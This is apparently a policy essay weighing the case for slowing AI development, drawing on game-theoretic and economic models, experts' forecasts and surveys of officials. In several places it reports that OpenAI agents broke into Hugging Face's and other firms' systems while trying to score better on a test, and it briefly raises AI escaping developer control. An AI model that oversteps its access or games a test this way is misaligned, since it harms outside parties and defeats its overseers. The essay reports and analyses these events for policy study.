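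Some opponents of a pause fear that society would face several years of progress at once when it ended. A ban on training large models would not necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms, and companies could use the accumulated chips and better algorithms once the ban lifted. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when it was released, and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If that rate continued through a two-year pause, the same computers could train a model to GPT-2's level more than six times as fast at the end of the pause as at the start.

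But the same economists also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing amounts of computation, partly because researchers need it for experiments. A halt to large training runs might therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Investors might also buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train bigger models. The argument against a pause therefore applies most to a short, sudden one and much less to a slowdown, which can end gradually.

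Opponents also worry that a slowdown would concentrate control over AI, because someone would have to decide who may train frontier models, and those decisions would probably favour a few large companies or a government. When employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July, critics immediately raised regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, according to The AI Daily Brief. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella supports deliberate pacing but wrote on social media that a "handful of entities" must not control it, the Associated Press reported.

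But a race to build AI also concentrates power. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research models for internal use. Power concentration was among the concerns the interviewees raised most often. An unregulated company whose AI improved itself in private could gain more control than a licensing agency would give it, so the objection is a stronger argument against badly designed slowdowns than against slowing AI in general.

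### When a state would choose to pause

The argument about rivals usually assumes that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when this is true. They model two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins safely scores 1. A state whose rival wins safely scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states score −*C*. For example, *C* = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

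In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. Racing also brings speed. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time, assuming fairly low uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale). A state that races against a pausing rival, with *W* at 1 and *C* at 5, can therefore expect 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The same formula gives the rest of this table, which shows the expected score of one of two equal states:

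| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. When *C* is 5, each state should do whatever it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on trust. When *C* is 10, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The thresholds between these cases are at about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing to the rival is less terrible (*W* = 0.7), they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then count on winning by racing.

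If one state has a lead large enough to win 95% of the time when both make the same choice, it does best to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until *C* passes about 3.9. It would almost certainly lose if it paused, so it gives up little by taking the risk of racing.

Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest does not always favour racing. They don't show that a moratorium is in any state's interest now, and they concede that the scope for one looks limited at present. Nobody can measure *C*, and governments act on their beliefs about it. The model also treats pausing as perfectly safe and lets a state that pauses build superintelligence later, so it describes a very careful slowdown more closely than a ban. If pausing left some danger, states would have less reason to choose it. The game has two players who each move once, with no domestic politics and no way to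 cheat on an agreement. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

The model helps explain why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about slowing AI, because *W* and *C* are largely value judgements. Someone who strongly fears a rival's victory will set *W* high, and someone who strongly fears losing control will set *C* high.

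### What the company leaders wanted

By September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies had taken sides, and each had an interest in the outcome. Amodei wanted a slowdown that would start with his own company, Anthropic, then extend to the industry and then the world. He had Anthropic's lead and planned share sale to protect. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that his plan also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres. These measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

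Altman agreed that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and said the tradeoff was worth it. He also called for an agreement between the US and China, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). OpenAI needed to regain trust after its agents caused the Hugging Face incident, and rules for every company would keep it from being the only one paying for extra safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work. He favoured a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, which could give Google and its peers influence over it.

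Elon Musk, who founded xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right". He also proposed that competitors get a week or two to review each new model before release. He pointed out that rivals would have a reason to find faults. But the reviews would also give xAI an early look at everyone else's work.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. He argued that companies already have a reason to align their agents, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", and that legal liability gives them another (quoted more fully in Kitson (2026), *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, noted that Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors. A slowdown that bound everyone could have left it behind. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers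 train on, and would probably sell fewer if development slowed. Huang said market forces made new laws unnecessary. He has also said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Zuckerberg's argument about market pressure is partly right, even though he has an interest in it. Customers will drop an agent that ignores their instructions. They have less reason to drop one that serves them well by harming other people, and the Hugging Face incident harmed outsiders. Liability can make a company pay for such harm, but only afterwards and only up to what the company is worth. Market pressure is therefore a better safeguard against everyday faults than against catastrophes.

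Support for slowing came mostly from companies near the front of the race. This is what we would expect if the companies were acting out of self-interest, but also if the people with the most capable models had seen the most worrying behaviour. Their public positions cannot show which explanation is right.

### China's reaction

China's government saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC News also quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America kept restricting China's access to computing power.

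Her question points to a tension in Amodei's plan, which the moratorium game helps explain. Chip controls widen the American lead, and in the model a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Supporters of the controls can answer that a lead gives America room to slow down and something to bargain with. Anthropic makes a separate argument that democracies must stay ahead, because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

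Neither the US nor the Chinese government had rejected every form of cooperation. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" when reporters asked about slowing down, but the White House later took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Both governments may care a lot about avoiding a catastrophe and still not trust each other enough to slow down.

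### Does evidence narrow the gap?

If the experts disagreed only about facts, events should gradually settle their disagreement. One way to check is to use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI's score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five, but an earlier study by the institute had also found forecasters underestimating progress on three other benchmarks.

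The pattern continued in spring 2026. Panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

These surprises changed few experts' minds about AI's overall impact. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the average expert's rating rose by 0.2 points and that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrived this century. The experts' record is a reason to plan for faster progress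 than the median expert predicts. It is a much weaker guide to whether to slow down, because faster progress would bring both the dangers and the cures sooner.

Debating the question has not closed the gap either. In 2023 the same institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people with opposing views on AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Neither group had changed its estimate much. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, but the answer to even one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

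A dramatic event can do more to change minds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies while trying to score better on a test. Axios reported that Altman, long a leading advocate of fast progress, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own model training. The incident also helped convince Amodei to support a slowdown, but Zuckerberg and Huang still opposed one. No survey has measured how the wider field reacted.

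The incident also fits both views that Field described. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so someone who sees AI as a tool can treat the incident as one company's security failure, to be fixed like any other. Amodei argues from the agents' behaviour, and expects that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. That depends on whether safeguards will improve as fast as capabilities, which the two sides already disagreed about before July.

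Measurement is more likely to help with the narrower question of whether AI is about to start speeding up its own development uncontrollably. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and whether regulators should set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response, though almost all wanted more transparency. The sample probably leaned towards people who take the idea seriously, since the team looked for researchers who had written about it, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

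Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on a standard index of capabilities. If that gain were above about 15%, each improvement would bring the next one sooner even if companies added no more staff or computing power. Their rough figure in September 2026 was 9% and rising. By that estimate, Amodei could be right that AI was speeding up its own development, and sceptics could also be right that the effect was not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without added resources.

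The estimate is based largely on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. To improve it, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

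## How can a policymaker decide when experts disagree?

Officials often have to decide before anyone has measured what they would like to know. Disagreement among experts matters to that decision when it is about something that would change the best choice, but it is not by itself a reason to act or to hold back. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of a serious infection at 50% and another puts it at 90%, both will still prescribe the antibiotic.

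The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose fast AI progress is dangerous with probability *p* and otherwise benign. A government can impose a pause, build the capacity to slow AI later, or do nothing. Each policy's score is the good it does minus the harm, compared with doing nothing, which always scores 0.

| Policy | Score if dangerous | Score if benign | Expected score |
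|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +60 | −20 | 80*p* − 20 |
| Build capacity | +30 | −2 | 32*p* − 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score weights each result by its probability. On this score, the pause beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25, but it beats building capacity only when *p* is above 0.375. Building capacity beats doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.06.

Disagreement about *p* affects the decision only when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, such as 0.375. If the estimates run from 0.4 to 0.9, all the experts should support the pause despite their wide disagreement, and if they run from 0.1 to 0.35, all should prefer building capacity. Expert disagreement alone therefore doesn't justify either waiting or acting.

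An official who distrusts every estimate of *p* can instead choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have done in the same circumstances. The pause's largest regret is 20 points, which occurs if AI is benign. The largest regret is 30 points for building capacity and 60 for doing nothing. An official following this rule would therefore choose the pause at any *p*, even if every expert thought the danger was one in a million. The rule makes most sense when nobody can defend any estimate, but AI researchers can usually defend at least a rough range.

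### Combining expert opinions

To calculate an expected score, an official needs a single *p*, but experts give many. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 20% and 0.1%. The simple average is 10%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, and this gives 1.6%. If those figures were *p* in the example, 10% would justify building capacity and 1.6% would justify doing nothing.

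The simple average makes sense when one group is right about how the world works but nobody can tell which. Averaging the odds gives much more weight to a confident "almost never", so it makes sense if the confidence of the people who say so is justified. To check this, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, asks experts questions whose answers he already knows and gives more weight to those who answer accurately and judge well how sure to be. His method would help more with forecasts of AI capabilities, which events soon confirm or refute, than with forecasts of catastrophe, because a good record of forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to a question that has never been settled.

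Policymakers can also put too much trust in a large number of experts. A thousand researchers who have read the same papers may share the same mistake, and surveying another thousand will not reveal it.

Averaging experts' estimates can mislead even when the experts are well chosen. Suppose a worried expert puts *p* at 0.7 and a sceptic puts it at 0.1, so their average is 0.4. They also disagree about how much a pause would gain in the dangerous case, and their average there is 60. Putting both averages into the example gives the pause an expected score of 12. But if the worried expert expects a gain of 100 and the sceptic expects 20, their own expected scores are 64 and −16, which average 24. If their estimates of the gain are swapped, their scores average 0, even though the average probability and average gain are the same in all three calculations.

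This is a practical problem because researchers' opinions on different questions about AI tend to be correlated, as Field's survey found. An official should ask each expert to assess the whole policy before averaging the results.

The average also doesn't show how much the government could gain by learning more. The pause is the best choice, with a score of 12, whether every expert says 0.4 or half say 0.7 and half say 0.1. But suppose that, in the second case, a study could show which half is right. The government would then pause if the answer was 0.7 and build capacity if it was 0.1, for an average score of 18.6. The study would be worth up to 6.6 points if it arrived in time.

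### Competence and stakes

In the example so far, the government carries out its policy well. Let *q* be the chance that it does. A botched pause scores 0 if AI is dangerous, because it fails to reduce the danger, and −30 if AI is benign, because it delays the benefits and leaves a bad rule behind. A botched capacity policy scores 0 if AI is dangerous and −5 if it is benign.

At *p* = 0.4, a pause has an expected score of 12 if it is done well and −18 if it is botched, so it breaks even when *q*, the chance that the government does the work well, is 0.6. Building capacity breaks even at about 0.22. If the government is certain to do the work well, the pause scores 12 and building capacity scores 10.8. A one-in-five chance of botching the policy (*q* = 0.8) reverses the ranking, with the pause scoring 6 and building capacity 8.04.

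The government's competence also matters to an official who wants to minimise the largest possible regret. If a government that would botch one policy would also botch the other, the pause's largest regret rises from 20 to 30, the same as for building capacity, so the rule can no longer decide between them.

Suppose a well-made pause gains 200 in the dangerous case instead of 60. Even at *q* = 0.5, the pause scores 25 and building capacity scores 3.9. If the gain from capacity grows in the same proportion, from 30 to 100, capacity scores 17.9. Under either assumption, a government with an even chance of making the pause badly should still attempt it.

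Stakes, probability and competence trade off against one another. People who argue that governments are too clumsy to pause AI have to estimate how clumsy they are and how much a good pause would achieve. If the stakes are enormous, a botched policy may also do enormous harm. If a botched pause lets a careless rival take the lead and scores −100 in the dangerous case, the score for the high-stakes pause drops from 25 to 5.

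The scores also contain value judgements, such as how many delayed cures equal one averted disaster. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) argues that policy this contested needs structured public deliberation more than technical calculation. Calculation can still show participants which of their disagreements matter.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to deploy

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A developer who waits can still build next year, but the wilderness can't be restored after building. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, building now has to do better than break even, because it removes the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and it exists even for people who don't mind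 risk.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value because each fears a different irreversible step. Laws can become entrenched, which is a reason to wait before regulating, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, which is a reason to wait before deploying.

Which of these is worth more depends on what people will learn and what they can still undo. In the example with *p* = 0.4 and a competent government, suppose that research will show within a year whether fast progress is dangerous. If a pause that starts next year would still gain 45 in the dangerous case, waiting has an expected score of 18, because the government would pause only if the research showed danger. Pausing now scores 12. If much of the damage would happen during the year and a late pause would gain only 20, waiting scores 8, which is worse than pausing now.

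But the government might also be able to lift a pause as soon as AI proves benign. If that reduces the harm of an unnecessary pause from 20 to 5, pausing now scores 21 and is better than waiting in both cases. All this assumes that the evidence arrives whether or not AI advances. If researchers can learn about a danger only by building the next model, a pause also delays the evidence.

Competition weakens the motive to wait. Real options theory, which applies the same logic to investment, predicts that investors facing great uncertainty will delay. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are doing the opposite with AI, even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their behaviour as a race to be first. The option to wait can therefore be worth little to any one company or country even when it is valuable to the world.

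### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle has several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. It fits the example well, because the pause can be the best choice even when *p* is far below 1. A stronger version forbids a technology until its developer shows that it is safe.

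Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it calls for, because regulating and leaving things alone both carry risks. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes an easily overlooked risk of slowing AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

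Sunstein still accepts some precaution. When nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, he thinks governments may reasonably guard against the worst outcome, as long as they take into account the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates.

Even then, officials have to decide whether "the worst outcome" means the most harm their policy could do or the worst situation that could arise, whatever the cause. The scores in the example measure only the effect of the policy. Doing nothing never scores below 0 and the pause can score −20, so an official who wants to avoid the worst score will do nothing. But suppose that, without any policy, the dangerous world is 100 points worse than the benign one. The worst outcome is then −100 after doing nothing, −70 after building capacity and −40 after a pause, so the same cautious official would choose the pause.

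Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out in 2003, is a less drastic way to handle uncertainty. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well across most plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. They simulate each candidate policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it fails, revise it to cope with them, and run the simulations again.

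A small version of this analysis lets *p* and *q* in the example each take every value from 0 to 1. The pause does more good than harm, on average, in 49% of the combinations, and building capacity does so in 73%. Building capacity does more harm than good mainly when the danger is unlikely and the government is inept. Its expected loss is at most 5 points, compared with at most 30 for the pause. But if a well-made pause gains 200 points in the dangerous case, the share of combinations in which the pause does more good than harm rises to 72%. These percentages treat every combination as equally plausible, so they are not probabilities. The result of a robust analysis also depends on which futures the analysts include, and experts who disagree about AI may also disagree about which to include.

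### How much risk is worth taking?

Economists have built several models of how fast AI should advance. They differ mostly in what they assume about the value of being richer, how people learn of dangers, and what a delay achieves.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. In this model, society should keep using the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Official figures in the United States imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is worth about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so society should keep using the AI. At 2% a year, the loss rises to 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once.

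How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit falls faster, at the next standard setting, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

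Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. The first column shows how fast the value of extra income declines as income rises, and 1.01 is close to logarithmic utility.

| Rate of decline | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they directly offset the risk of death. So the result depends far more on whether AI will cure diseases than on how rich it will make people.

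Jones says he made up his yearly risks for illustration, and he leaves out the possibility that safety research could lower them during a delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error. The corrected code showed that pausing was best in some cases where the original table had favored no pause, so an official who relied on that table would have chosen wrongly in those cases.

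Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. When he also assumes that safety improves over time, the best choice is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the finished system. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

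His simpler timing models probably overstate the harm of delay. They assume that everyone has a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 1% of the world's population a year. About a third as many people alive today would therefore die during a short delay as the models imply, and somewhat longer delays would be justified.

Other critics object to the framing of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. A critic on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the paper examines one ethical view, which may be only part of the right one.

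### How people learn about the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back. The longer people go without one, the more confident they become that the technology is safe. The paper's main illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an expected wait of 20 years. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%.

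The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. With the illustrative numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower for the better technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices little by comparison when the benefits keep growing. If the possible damage is small, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

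In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government that knew the damage in each industry could correct this with a tax. Otherwise, it could keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Because the model is about using AI rather than developing it, it supports delaying AI in power grids, for example, more directly than it supports a pause on training.

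Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and is harmful with probability *m*. Second-period results count 90% as much as first-period results. A government that could not learn would adopt AI only if *m* was below a third. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can drop it in the second if it is. The expected net benefit is then 1 − 3*m* from the first period plus 0.9 × (1 − *m*) from the second, which is positive until *m* reaches about 0.49. If *m* is between a third and 0.49, the government should adopt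 AI despite an expected loss in the first period, because it learns whether to continue.

That calculation assumes the government can withdraw AI. If it can't, full adoption is best only when *m* is below about 0.21. So Gans's argument is persuasive for a chatbot in a tax office, but much less so for a model that could escape its developers' control.

People probably learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a regulator oversees a company that knows at least as much as she does but takes more risk than society would like. She doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that her best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up its technology in each period and which she adjusts as evidence comes in. If the company learns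 something alarming, it can go slower than the cap without penalty, so its private knowledge benefits everyone. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so companies can trust her to keep it.

The proof covers only the form of the rule, not how high the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

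### What a delay achieves

A delay reduces danger only if someone uses it well, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds its model around this unknown. Gan points out that slowing down does not by itself make each step to a stronger model less dangerous, and it prolongs exposure to existing models. If a company spends a pause serving customers and does no safety research, the total risk can rise.

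Regulators might want to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that AI will arrive no more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan works out when they can keep both promises. In his scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the allowed risk without new safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. He assumes each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power, or about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay it can take at most 30. Regulators therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as he assumes.

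In his preferred plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research for some months, then follows its original development path. By then it has more chips, so development needs a smaller share of them. If its computing power has quadrupled in a year, an eighth of it can do the work that half did before, and the rest can go on improving safety. At the lowest productivity at which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have gotten from AI services over five years.

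The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would put it far lower. Gan's more useful result is that a regulator cannot safely promise both a ceiling and a deadline without evidence that safety research works.

The one-year delay is also an estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader who pauses alone and finds that a follower overtakes the leader after about 12 months, whether the rapid phase of AI development would have taken 18 months or 36. This result agrees with the AI Futures Project's figure for how long a rival would need to catch up, though the two estimates may not be independent.

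Rivalry between companies can increase the risk from AI even without a foreign competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect that reaching artificial general intelligence will, on average, leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by companies can help in some circumstances. However, mergers would also concentrate control over AI, which the model's measure of catastrophe does not cover.

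Governments can also spend money to reduce the risk without slowing AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. He assumes that spending could remove only part of the risk, and tries many values for the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. In most of these cases, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

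## How well do officials understand AI, and how much does it matter?

Officials need some grasp of AI to use any of these methods, if only to judge whose estimates to put into them. Researchers have surveyed several groups of American officials since 2021, mostly asking what the officials thought about AI or how informed they felt. None of the surveys below tested what officials knew about AI.

The largest surveys of officials predate most of today's AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Across both surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had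 little reason to prepare.

Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. These big changes in a single year may mean that officials had learned something about AI, or only that they had heard a lot more about it.

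*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports on a survey of 129 state legislators from the winter of 2021–22, in which 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

A newer poll suggests that lawmakers can use AI without knowing how to govern it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous March 2026 survey answered by 40 of the state's 132 legislators. Most used AI in their work, yet 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, while Republicans leaned towards state regulation (40%) over federal (28%). The poll is tiny and covers one state,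 but it is among the few taken since politicians began using AI daily.

The 30% of local officials who felt adequately informed were not necessarily the ones who knew most. An official who has read a lot about AI may feel less ready to legislate than one who has read little, because she knows how much is unsettled.

What officials write is better evidence of their understanding of AI than how they feel about it. Many states have set up committees to study AI, and in *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 reports these committees had published. The reports discussed benefits more than risks. They described risks briefly and vaguely, and covered only some of those that researchers have catalogued. Some of this may reflect priorities rather than ignorance, since a state committee has no duty to discuss every known risk. The vagueness is harder to excuse,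 because legislators need a precise description of a risk to draft a rule against it.

### Stories and expert information

If officials lack knowledge, experts could send them more information. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested how legislators respond to this. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics.

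Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The gap between those two increases was too small to show that stories worked better. The ethical version did as well as the competitive one.

In a later article, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment measured attention rather than persuasion. A legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest may read the research or may remember only the arrest. Nobody tested what the recipients had learned or tracked how they later voted. The experiment does show that an advocate with a good anecdote can get a legislator's attention as easily as an expert with data. That is worrying if the anecdote is unrepresentative, and both sides of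 the dispute over slowing AI have plenty of anecdotes.

Information also tended to reach the legislatures that needed it least, because those with more staff and longer sessions engaged with it more. However, legislators in states without AI laws were more interested than those in states that had already passed some.

### What national security officials think of their own side

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people much closer than town councillors to decisions about an AI emergency. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 national security specialists, collected between 30 April and 15 July. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. The institute recruited them through professional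 networks, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues.

Many of them wrote that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is advancing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one said. Others complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government depends on vendors whose claims it cannot independently test. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

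Respondents made these comments in answer to a question about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which presupposes that there is one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also don't give percentages for most of the written answers. So the survey shows that some well-placed insiders see a serious lack of expertise, but not how many.

The respondents described officials both overestimating and underestimating AI. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Another thought colleagues wrongly believe they have time to plan. Both can be right. Officials may buy a system that fails in the field because they overestimate today's AI, or have no plan for next year's systems because they underestimate what those will do.

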